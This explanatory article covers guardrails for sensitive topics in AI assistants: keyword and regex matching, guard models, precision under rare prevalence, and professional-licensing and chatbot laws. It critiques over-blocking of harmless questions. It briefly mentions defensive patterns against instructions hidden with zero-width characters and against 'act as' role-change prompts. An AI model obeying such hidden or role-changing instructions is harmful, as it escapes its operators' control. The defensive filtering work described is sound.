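# Guardrails for sensitive topics in AI assistants: keyword triggers, block and allow lists, and escalation by intent

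## What is a topic guardrail, and how is its accuracy measured?

A topic guardrail is a check outside an AI assistant's main model that detects messages or answers on a particular subject and can change what happens next. Companies use them to keep assistants away from subjects such as diagnoses, legal disputes and investments, where a wrong answer can hurt a customer or get the company sued. The simplest guardrails look for words on a list, while others use a second model to classify what a message is about. After a match, the system may show a fixed refusal, send the question to a stricter model or transfer the customer to a member of staff.

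AI assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further on conversations in which it writes one participant's lines. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source: OpenAI, the business that built the application, the end user, the assistant, or a tool such as a web search. The model receives this list and generates the next message.

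A chat assistant usually has a system prompt, a block of instructions and background that comes before the user's first message. A bank's system prompt might say that the assistant serves retail customers and must not recommend investments. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the company, which develops the Claude models, uses one in its own apps to supply the current date and to encourage habits such as a particular format for computer code. OpenAI calls the business's version a "developer message" and keeps the word "system" for its own. A system prompt is not a guardrail in the sense used here, because it works only as far as the main model follows it.

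### A bank that does not want to give investment advice

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a guardrail product. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. The bank gives the topic a name and a definition of at most 200 characters, and it can add up to five sample phrases. The example definition covers questions and recommendations about where to put money or other assets to earn a return or meet a financial goal.

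Suppose four messages reach this bank. The first is one of AWS's sample phrases and the other three are inventions.

- "Should I invest in gold?"
- "My savings lose value every year. Where would you put them?"
- "What is the annual fee on your gold card?"
- "What does the word bond mean?"

The bank wants to stop the first two. The gold question asks outright for a recommendation about an asset. The savings question also asks for a recommendation, and arguably for more, since the customer wants the bank to choose, but it contains neither the word "invest" nor the name of any investment. The card question should go through because "gold" is part of the name of one of the bank's products, and the customer is entitled to know the fee. The bond question should also go through because a definition is not a recommendation. A block list containing "gold" and "bond" would stop these two harmless messages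 and miss the savings question.

Another bank could define financial advice differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* defines it more narrowly, as a personalised recommendation to buy, sell, hold or allocate among specific investment products. Under that definition, the savings question is a problem only if the assistant steers the customer towards particular products, whereas AWS's definition covers the question itself. Legal duties may also affect the definition, which someone has to settle before anyone can say that a guardrail has made a mistake.

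### Sensitive topics and harmful requests

All four messages are lawful, and human advisers answer the first two for a living. Investment advice is therefore a sensitive topic, meaning a subject that people may discuss but that needs care. A harmful request is one the assistant should not fulfil for anybody, such as a request for working malware. Anthropic's policy treats the two differently. It bans some uses outright, including weapons development and malicious code. It allows legal, medical and financial recommendations if a qualified person reviews them before they go out as advice and the recipient is told that AI helped produce them.

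AWS's product has a similar division. *Create your guardrail* lists ready-made filters for hate, violence, misconduct and a few other categories, but customers write their own definitions of denied topics. They have to, because a question that a bank wants to block can be routine for a stockbroker. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) trains classifiers to detect prompts that are off-topic for a given assistant, even if they are harmless. The method has conceptual problems when the system prompt is very open-ended, presumably because hardly anything then counts as off-topic.

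Refusal is often the right response to a harmful request, but a flat refusal on a sensitive topic can leave a customer with a real problem and no idea where to get help.

### Fixed rules, a separate classifier and the main model

Fixed rules compare text with a list or a pattern. For example, AWS's word filter blocks exact matches of words and phrases the customer enters, such as competitors' names, and includes an optional profanity list. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same text, and anyone can look up why it fired.

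A separate classifier is a model that sorts messages. Some are small models trained for one topic. Others are guard models, which are language models that only classify text against a policy. *guardscope* (2026), a paper on runtime controls for AI agents, gives Llama Guard as an example. AWS's denied topics also work by meaning, and AWS tells customers to use the word filter instead for particular names or words. Only a check that works by meaning has much chance of handling the savings question correctly.

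The third layer is the main model's own trained behaviour, which may surprise the bank. The October 2025 *Model Spec* tells OpenAI's models to give information on legal, medical and financial matters, with a short disclaimer, but not the definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. (OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, mostly on other subjects, according to its *Model Release Notes*.) In one worked example, a user asks whether to buy stock in a fictional company, Acme. In the approved reply, the model declines to give direct financial advice, says that broad index funds suit most people better than single stocks, and offers to set out the case for and against Acme. OpenAI marks a reply that only declines as a violation.

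The bank wants something close to that second reply. OpenAI lets businesses override this default, so the bank can put a stricter rule in its prompt. Without that rule, a model that behaves as OpenAI intends will discuss index funds with the bank's customers.

Even a clear instruction may not be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not fully match the Model Spec, because training can lag behind a new version and cannot cover every situation, and a model may learn something different from what the trainers meant. It also describes monitoring and policy enforcement as further parts of the product. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that most closed models available over the internet have some built-in safety mechanism, such as input and output filters. Developers who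 run open models more often have to assemble their own.

Each layer's strengths follow from an old trade-off between rules and judgment, which *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) discusses as a question of how to guide a model. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder to get around by argument, but they fail in cases that nobody foresaw. Judgment adapts to such cases but is harder to predict or audit. A word list relies most on rules, the main model relies most on judgment, and the classifier is somewhere between.

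Some practitioners think companies rely too heavily on the outer layers. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that guardrails must be lightweight because they run on every use, and so tend to miss a misleading financial answer that contains no forbidden word. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this market, so the remedy they recommend warrants some caution. The savings question suggests that they are right about word lists, but how far their criticism applies to classifiers depends on measured error rates.

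### Where the check sits

A check on the user's message runs before the main model answers. If the check flags the message, the main model doesn't need to generate a response, which saves time and money. However, the check can use only the question to judge whether to flag it.

An output check runs after the main model has drafted its reply and before the customer sees it. The savings question is easier to handle at this stage, because a reply that recommends a particular fund is less vague than the question. The check can also catch advice that nobody asked for, such as a sales pitch for a fund added to the definition of a bond. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for AI agents, the output check is the last step before the user sees the answer, and it can block an answer even when an attacker has already influenced the agent. The framework uses the same language model to classify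 inputs and outputs, which keeps maintenance simple but presumably also means that both checks have the same blind spots. AWS lets customers turn the topic check on separately for questions and answers, and choose for each whether a match blocks the text or only returns a report that the topic came up.

A guardrail may also need the earlier conversation to interpret a message correctly. Suppose a customer mentions a savings account, asks what a bond is, gets a definition and writes, "And would that be better for me?" Only the earlier messages show that this is a request for investment advice. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the same point about self-harm: a request that looks ordinary can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. The company trained its model to take such signs into account, and reports that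 safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in its internal tests. Those tests measured the assistant's replies, not a separate guardrail, but a guardrail that looks at one message at a time lacks the same information. However, including earlier messages gives each check more text to process, and one early question about shares may make the guardrail more likely to flag everything that follows.

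### Counting the mistakes

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a guard program for such a model can avoid both blocking allowed outputs and passing forbidden ones if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm is hard to imagine for "investment advice" in ordinary language, so some mistakes are probably unavoidable. The theorem gives no error rate, so measuring a guardrail's accuracy requires counting its mistakes.

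To measure a guardrail's accuracy, people usually label a sample of messages, run the guardrail on them and compare its decisions with the labels. Here are invented counts for 10,000 messages to the bank, of which 100 ask for investment advice.

| | Guardrail stops it | Guardrail lets it through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asks for investment advice | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
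| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Four figures come out of this table, and Google gives the standard definitions in its guide for developers. Recall is the share of messages the guardrail should catch that it does catch: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it stops by mistake: 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of stopped messages that deserved it: 90 of 288, or about 31%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

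F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is 0.46, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.61. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two, so a guardrail must do well on both to get a high F1.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 97.9%. A guardrail that never fires would score 99%, because it would get all 9,900 harmless messages right, even though it would miss every request for investment advice. When sensitive messages are rare, accuracy mostly depends on how rare they are.

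Precision has a related weakness that is easier to overlook. If *p* is the share of messages that are sensitive, then, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out,

precision = *p* × recall / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

With the same 90% recall and 2% false positive rate, the bank's guardrail would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.94 on a sample in which half the messages ask for advice. A vendor could report the 98% in good faith, and the bank would still find that two out of three stops in live use were mistakes.

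*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows the effect with a real detector in another field. The detector's precision was 1.00 on a pool of data where 100% of cases were positive, and 0.91 on a pool where 82% were. On a third pool, where 10.5% were positive, precision fell to 0.18, almost exactly the value the formula above had predicted.

Real assistants can face much rarer topics. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the bank's guardrail had the same recall and false positive rate on a topic that made up 0.05% of messages, about 2% of its stops would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to roughly 0.045%. OpenAI compares the problem to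 testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, and it accepts some false positives to keep recall useful.

Recall and the false positive rate are safer to carry from a test to a live product because they do not depend on *p*, but they still vary with the messages chosen for the test. A set of harmless messages about gold cards and bond definitions will produce more false alarms than a normal day's messages about lost passwords and opening hours. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its own evaluations do not represent average use, because it deliberately picks difficult cases.

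They also depend on the threshold the operator chooses. Most classifiers give each message a score, and a message counts as a match if its score is above the threshold. A lower threshold tends to catch more messages like the savings question, but also to stop more like the one about the gold card. A higher threshold does the reverse. The right choice depends on what happens to a stopped message. If the customer just gets a slightly more careful answer, the bank can tolerate many false alarms. But if each false alarm ends the chat or takes ten minutes of an adviser's time, 198 of them for every 90 correct stops may be too many.

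## Which medical, legal and financial questions is a guardrail meant to catch?

Most rules on professional advice separate general information from advice fitted to one person's circumstances. For example, a leaflet on how bond funds work is general information, but an adviser who recommends a particular fund after reviewing a customer's savings, age and debts is giving advice and usually needs a licence. Legislatures and AI companies both use some version of this distinction but draw the line in different places.

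### Questions that share their words

A request for information and a request for advice can look very similar.

| Field | Asks for information | Asks for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | "How does a bond fund differ from a savings account?" | "Should I move my savings account into a bond fund?" |
| Law | "How much notice must a landlord give before an eviction?" | "My landlord gave me an eviction notice. Should I leave or fight it?" |
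| Medicine | "Does ibuprofen raise blood pressure?" | "My blood pressure is 150 over 95. Can I keep taking ibuprofen?" |

A block list containing "bond fund", "eviction" or "ibuprofen" would treat requests for general information and requests for tailored advice the same way. Adding "I" and "my" to the rule doesn't help much. "My landlord says he can change the locks without going to court. Is he right?" mentions a personal situation, but a general statement of the law answers it. "How much should a 62-year-old with $40,000 and a mortgage put in bonds?" contains neither word but calls for a tailored answer.

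Licensing laws regulate whoever answers these questions, so checking the user's message amounts to guessing what the main model will say. If a customer asks whether to move her savings into a bond fund, the assistant could tell her to move half. It could also explain that a bond fund can lose value, that a savings account normally can't, and that the choice depends on when she needs the money. The first reply is advice, and the second is much closer to information. A bank that blocks the question is stricter than licensing law requires, which may be sensible if it doesn't trust the assistant's reply.

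### What the licensing laws cover

Each US state regulates the practice of law. New York's Judiciary Law bars people from practising as lawyers unless they are admitted and registered, but the courts have had to decide what counts as practice. In 1967 the state's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions by Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer. The court adopted the reasoning of a dissenting judge in the lower court, who thought the book offered general advice on common problems and did not advise any identifiable person on a specific one.

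Software is harder to classify because it responds to the user. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked questions and filled in legal forms, amounted to the unlicensed practice of law. The Texas legislature soon exempted such software if it carried a clear notice that it was not a substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then vacated the ruling. A chatbot that proposes a defence against a user's eviction goes much further than Quicken Family Lawyer did.

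The main US federal statute on investment advice is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It covers people who, for pay, make a business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. It excludes genuine financial publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to investment newsletters because their advice was impersonal and not tailored to any one client's portfolio. European Union law makes a similar distinction more directly, by defining investment advice as a personal recommendation about financial instruments.

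Whether either law applies also depends on the asset. Shares in a gold fund are securities and gold coins generally aren't, so whether the US statute covers an answer to "Should I invest in gold?" could depend on what kind of investment the customer means.

Medicine has separate rules for practitioners and for products. New York's Education Law defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for a human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition. Practising without a licence is a felony there, and using a professional title without one is a misdemeanour.

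The federal Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. It also excluded some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the second exclusion. A company's marketing is evidence of what it intends, so the same answer about ibuprofen may raise more legal questions in an app sold for managing high blood pressure than in a general assistant.

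### Laws aimed at chatbots

Since 2025, states have added laws that explicitly address AI. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts over 280 bills on AI in health care introduced in the first half of 2026, of which 29 became law, across 20 states. Requirements differ considerably among the measures most relevant to professional advice and to companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or support.

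| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI therapy | In force since August 2025 | Ban on therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| California AB 489, implied health licences | In force since January 2026 | Ban on terms implying that a licensed human gives the advice |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, plus detection and referral of users in crisis |
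| California AB 1979, AI in clinical care | Signed in 2026 | Ban on AI performing licensed clinical functions independently |
| California SB 903, AI psychotherapy | Vetoed in 2026 | Would have banned psychotherapy by AI |
| New York S10675, professional impersonation | Bill introduced in August 2026 | Would ban knowing impersonation and require disclosure |
| New York, children's companion chatbots | Signed in October 2026, in force from January 2027 | Ban on 12 kinds of unsafe feature, plus age checks |

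Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent before using it on recorded or transcribed sessions. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce treatment plans without the professional's approval. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation.

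The Act defines therapeutic communication as an interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural health. Its examples include reassurance and empathy in response to distress. If an assistant in a clinic's app replied, "That sounds exhausting. Have you tried writing your worries down before bed?", that could well be therapeutic communication. The same suggestion in a public self-help guide would be exempt, as long as the guide did not purport to offer therapy.

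Illinois bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", which may conflict with some guardrails. A therapist whose software flagged suicidal messages would seem to break this rule, even though California requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but their rules vary. According to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), Maine treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, and Vermont prohibits AI from delivering mental health services independently. Tennessee's law applies to AI systems that advertise or represent themselves as qualified mental health professionals, so a supportive chatbot that makes no such claim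 may still be able to operate there. According to *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (MultiState), Idaho has a similar law, and Utah permits mental health chatbots that make the proper disclosures.

California nearly banned AI psychotherapy. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind SB 903, told Ibarra (2026), in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*, that AI should be allowed to do administrative work and support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and signed AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). AB 1979 deals with AI inside health care organisations. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the July version, which requires health facilities, clinics and group practices to take reasonable steps to protect their professionals'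 independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. It also bars them from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in clinical work that needs a licence.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits terms, letters or phrases, in an AI product's advertising or in the way it works, that suggest a licensed human is providing its health advice. The bill does not prohibit the advice itself, so an assistant can explain a blood test, but it can't sign the explanation "Dr. Lee, MD". Each prohibited use is a separate violation, and the board that licenses the relevant profession enforces the rule.

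SB 243 is mainly about safety. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), its main duties are to tell users that they are not talking to a human, have a protocol for mental health crises, and protect minors, for example by blocking sexual content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so the operator needs a way to detect these users. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it normally doesn't cover the bank's assistant.

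Other states have followed. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that New York, California and Hawaii had such laws in force by September 2026, and that laws in nine more states would take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require disclosure and crisis protocols, and ban misrepresenting a chatbot as a licensed service. Gluck and Fryc, who track chatbot bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, warn that definitions of "chatbot" vary so widely that similar systems may face different duties in different states.

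New York's newest law covers children. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the state attorney general can sue developers who break it, and that penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that providers will also have to verify users' ages by several methods, including at least one that does not rely on government identification.

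New York's successive drafts of a bill to regulate professional advice from chatbots show how hard it is to define what to prohibit. The first draft, the March 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), would have barred a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime under the state's licensing laws if a person gave it. It would also have barred all medical or psychological advice. Read literally, that could have covered a sentence on whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure.

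A later version extended the idea to law and other professions. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that the bill would have let people sue for their actual losses, and that a disclaimer saying the chatbot was not human would not have been a defence. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepted that a chatbot with an invented bar number was a real consumer problem, but objected that the bill went far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess where lawful information ended.

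In May 2026 the sponsors of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) dropped its wording about substantive advice. The amended bill would instead bar operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would break licensing law if a person did it. The Senate sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). In August Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a very similar bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which also covers schoolteachers. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day.

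The August bill also gives companies a reason to install guardrails. An operator would not be liable if a user deliberately circumvented its safeguards to make the chatbot impersonate a professional. An operator with no safeguards would find that defence harder to use, unless the user had broken its terms of service.

### Company policies and guard models

AI companies' usage policies differ in similar ways. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic similarly requires professional review. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models bans the unlicensed practice of any profession, including finance, law and medicine. Google's policy on generative AI is closer to California's AB 489 and the later New York drafts, because it targets misleading claims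 of expertise in areas such as health, finance and law.

These policies govern what customers do with the models. They don't necessarily stop the model from answering, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* shows.

Guard models apply simpler rules. Meta's Llama Guard, a family of guard models, receives a list of prohibited categories along with the text to classify. The first version, released in 2023, had no category for professional advice. Later versions added "Specialized Advice", which covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice and also statements that dangerous activities or objects are safe. The category doesn't mention a licence or a professional's review, and a guard model couldn't check for either from the text alone. Applied literally, the category would cause the model to flag a medical answer even if a doctor had approved it.

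"Specialised" is also a different test from "tailored". An explanation of how ibuprofen affects blood pressure is specialised but not tailored to anyone, while "You should sell your shares and pay off the mortgage" is personal advice that takes hardly any specialised knowledge. A company that uses such a category unchanged may end up with a policy that matches neither the law nor its supplier's terms.

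The category is text that a company can rewrite. The prompt also works with other models. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave Llama Guard's template to two of OpenAI's general-purpose models and used them as guards. They assume that general-purpose guardrails shouldn't need specialised knowledge of a field. This is reasonable for requests to build a bomb but less convincing for professional advice, because telling a standard dosage guideline from a treatment decision can take some medical knowledge.

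The paper also gives a reason to test a category in the setting where it will be used. Its main experiment attached five Wikipedia documents to each of 6,795 harmful queries, as many assistants attach reference material to a user's question. The documents did not make any query less harmful, but the guards changed their decisions in 10.9% of cases on average, and about 72% of those changes turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The queries were harmful requests rather than requests for advice, so a bank should expect different figures. But it might attach a fund's factsheet to many questions, and that could change how the guard applies the category.

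### Protection and access

Regulators argue that licensing gives people some assurance about who is advising them, and a remedy if the advice is bad. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* reports that the state's licensing regulator defended the therapy Act by saying that people deserve real, qualified professionals and that programs drawing on material from all over the internet harm patients. The argument for licensing is strongest where the user can't easily judge the answer and a mistake is hard to undo, as with a missed court deadline or a change of medication.

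Professional bodies have their own interests too. *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) describes the Act as aiming to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers as well as its patients. The safety argument may still be right, but legislators should ask for evidence of harm and not rely only on the profession's word.

The argument against blocking these questions starts with people who have no professional to ask. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* notes that people use both specialised and general chatbots for mental health support because they are cheap and available at any hour.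 If a guardrail blocks a tenant's question about an eviction, she still has no lawyer, and she may search the web, ask a friend or miss the hearing.

Some professionals share this concern. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), a committee of lawyers supported an early version of the impersonation bill because unregulated chatbots can mislead the public and expose people to harm. But the committee objected to a single rule for professions as different as medicine, land surveying and interior design, warning that it could discourage legitimate uses of AI. It recommended starting with the fields where health, safety or constitutional rights are most directly at stake.

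Regulators can also recognise a category between information and full advice. In December 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set out rules for "targeted support", which lets authorised firms suggest products or actions to groups of customers with common characteristics, without assessing each person's full circumstances. A guardrail that distinguishes only between information and advice would have to classify targeted support as one or the other.

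Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the assistant with. There is a good case for blocking tailored answers and referring users to a competent professional if they would otherwise consult one. If they would otherwise get no help, even an imperfect answer may be worth having, provided that it is right often enough and the user knows its limits. The right guardrail will therefore differ between a private bank whose customers already have advisers and a free housing helpline. It also depends on how often the guardrail blocks harmless questions, since that deprives users of an answer and protects no one.

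### Writing the rule

The bank could start with a denied topic defined like this:

> A request for a recommendation to buy, sell, hold or choose investments, given the customer's own money, goals or circumstances.

The definition covers the request to move savings into a bond fund and excludes the question about how the two products differ. It is less clear about "Should I invest in gold?", where the customer wants a recommendation but hasn't described their circumstances, so two people labelling test messages could reasonably disagree. Since the bank wants to stop that question, it should add it as a sample phrase.

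Other facts that the law depends on may not appear in the conversation. A classifier can't tell from "What should I do about my panic attacks?" whether a therapist will review the reply, how the company advertises the product or which state the user is in. The company knows the first two and can often find out the third, so it can write different rules for each product. A clinic in Illinois might let its assistant book appointments but pass questions about symptoms to a therapist. A general assistant in Utah could give a fuller answer with the required disclosures.

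A company can also keep a separate word list for each product, but no list of medical terms will reliably separate the two questions about ibuprofen. Word lists are more useful for California's rule on implied licences, because the law refers to terms, letters and phrases. A company can search its assistant's replies for protected titles before users see them. But that search would flag both "I am a licensed psychologist", which is a violation, and "A licensed psychologist could help with this", which is a sensible referral. It would also miss a reply that begins "In my twenty years of treating patients", because that contains no title. The California Board of Psychology reads the law as covering any use of AI by the people and businesses it regulates that leads the public to believe a licensed professional is providing the service. That would presumably include the reply about treating patients.

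## How do keyword triggers, block lists and allow lists decide?

A keyword trigger fires if a message contains any term on a list. Someone must first decide what counts as a match. For example, a bank that lists "invest" must decide whether "Investing", "reinvest" and "investigate" also match.

### Cleaning up the text

Computers treat "Invest" and "invest" as different strings, so most filters ignore case, usually by converting both the message and the list to lower case. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* describes a filter in which the operator sets case sensitivity for each keyword, so that "CONFIDENTIAL" can match only in capitals. A bank that doesn't want its assistant to discuss a competitor called Chase could use such a setting to let through "Can you chase up my refund?", but the filter would then miss messages with the competitor's name in lower case.

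Many filters also ignore some differences in punctuation, spacing and accents. Rahbar, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Topic Matching in the Wild*, tested a keyword matcher on transcripts of customer service calls at 11 companies. The matcher treats variants of hyphenation, punctuation and numbers as equivalent. It also still matches a phrase when it contains filler words, because callers hesitate and repeat themselves. Google Cloud's reference page for programmers, *Class Guardrail.ContentFilter (0.4.0)*, describes an option to ignore accents.

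Exact matching can miss a word that contains lookalike or invisible characters. Stream's chat and moderation software can treat lookalike letters as the plain letter, so that a Cyrillic "о" doesn't hide the word "gold", but the operator has to turn this on. Kong makes a gateway, software that passes requests from applications to language models. Kong's *AI Prompt Guard Policy* includes patterns that detect zero-width characters, which don't appear on screen. The patterns are mainly meant to catch attackers who hide instructions this way, but a zero-width character in the middle of "invest" would also prevent an exact match.

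Cleaning the text can create unintended matches. A filter that deletes all spaces will catch "i n v e s t", but it will also match "gold" in "using old", which becomes "usingold".

The order of the steps also affects what a keyword check catches. ByteChef, which makes workflow software, runs its check on the raw message so that keyword entries match as the operator wrote them. If an earlier step had replaced names and numbers with placeholders, an entry containing a name might never match.

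### Whole words and parts of words

The simplest comparison, substring matching, looks for the entry anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. Whole-word matching also requires the word to begin and end where the entry does. The chat service Discord's moderation tool offers both, plus two options in between. According to Discord's *Auto Moderation*, an operator chooses among them by putting an asterisk at the start or end of a keyword.

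The table shows what each option does with "invest". The last column uses a stemmer, a program that strips word endings so that related words share a stem. It follows the rules Martin Porter published in 1980, which are still widely used.

| Word in the message | Whole word | Start of word | End of word | Anywhere | Same stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| investing | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
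| investment | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| investor | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| reinvest | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| investigate | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A filter that matches "invest" as a substring blocks "Please investigate a charge on my card", which may be a report of fraud. A filter that matches it only as a whole word lets through "Is investing in shares a good idea?" Stemming, which reduces words to a base form before matching, handles both correctly but misses "investor" and "reinvest". It also creates false matches. Because "sharing" reduces to "share", a list meant for company shares would block a customer who asks how to stop sharing an account with an ex-husband.

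Short block list entries are the most likely to match inside unrelated words. Protect AI's *Ban substrings* documents a prompt scanner and gives a sample list of financial companies, to be matched anywhere in the text regardless of capitalization. One entry is "Citi", which also occurs in "exciting" and in "Which cities have a branch?" Moderators call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. The sample list also lacks a comma between "Chase" and "M1 Finance", so Python joins them into one entry, "ChaseM1 Finance", which customers are unlikely to type. The missing comma probably helps, because "Chase" as a substring would have stopped every message containing "purchase".

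Filters define "whole word" differently. ByteChef counts letters, digits and underscores as parts of a word, so it matches "gold" in "gold?" and "gold-backed" but not in "gold_card". Discord requires whitespace around a whole word. Read literally, that rule would miss "gold" in "Should I invest in gold?" because a question mark follows it. Chinese and Japanese don't normally put spaces between words, so a filter for those languages needs either substring matching or a separate program that splits the text into words.

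### Patterns and phrases

A regular expression gives the operator finer control. For example:

`(?i)\binvest(s|ed|ing|ments?|ors?)?\b`

Here `(?i)` makes the pattern ignore case, and each `\b` requires a word boundary. The brackets list the permitted endings, separated by `|`, and a question mark makes whatever comes before it optional. The pattern matches "investing", "investments" and "investor" but not "investigate" or "reinvest".

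A shorter pattern, `invest(?!igat)`, matches "invest" anywhere unless "igat" follows, so it also catches "reinvest". Kong accepts patterns in a widely used notation that supports this kind of exclusion. Discord accepts only the version used by the programming language Rust, whose standard regular expression library doesn't support it, so the pattern won't work there. A company that copies patterns from one product to another needs to test them again.

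Phrases cause fewer false alarms than single words because they supply some context. The entry "invest in gold" doesn't match questions about gold cards, but it also misses "invest a little in gold". LiteLLM, another gateway, matches single words whole but matches longer phrases as substrings, so the entry "buy stock" would match "buy stockings". A phrase can also be as ambiguous as a word. Cloudera's sample list includes "act as", presumably to stop people telling the model to act as something else, but at a bank that entry would also block "Can my brother act as guarantor?"

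A proximity rule requires two expressions to occur near each other. This one fires if "invest" or "gold" follows "should I" with at most four words in between:

`(?i)\bshould i\b(\W+\w+){0,4}\W+(invest|gold)\b`

It matches "Should I invest in gold?" and "Should I put it all in gold?" but not the question about the card's annual fee. It also matches "Should I upgrade to the gold card?" and misses "Is gold a good buy?" The operator could add a pattern for each of these, but the list becomes harder to check as it grows, and a change that fixes the result for one message may break it for another.

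### The four messages

Suppose the bank blocks the whole words "invest", "gold" and "bond". The last column shows the effect of adding "gold card" as an exception.

| Message | Entries that match | Block list alone | With the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I invest in gold?" | invest, gold | Stopped, correctly | Stopped, correctly |
| "My savings lose value every year. Where would you put them?" | None | Let through, wrongly | Let through, wrongly |
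| "What is the annual fee on your gold card?" | gold | Stopped, wrongly | Let through, correctly |
| "What does the word bond mean?" | bond | Stopped, wrongly | Stopped, wrongly |

The list alone gets only one of these deliberately awkward messages right, and substring matching would give the same result.

The savings question is the hardest to catch. The bank could add "savings" as a keyword, but then it would stop everyone who asks about a savings account. "Lose", "value" and "put" are no better. A keyword works well if it is common in the messages the bank wants to stop and rare in the rest, and this question has no such word.

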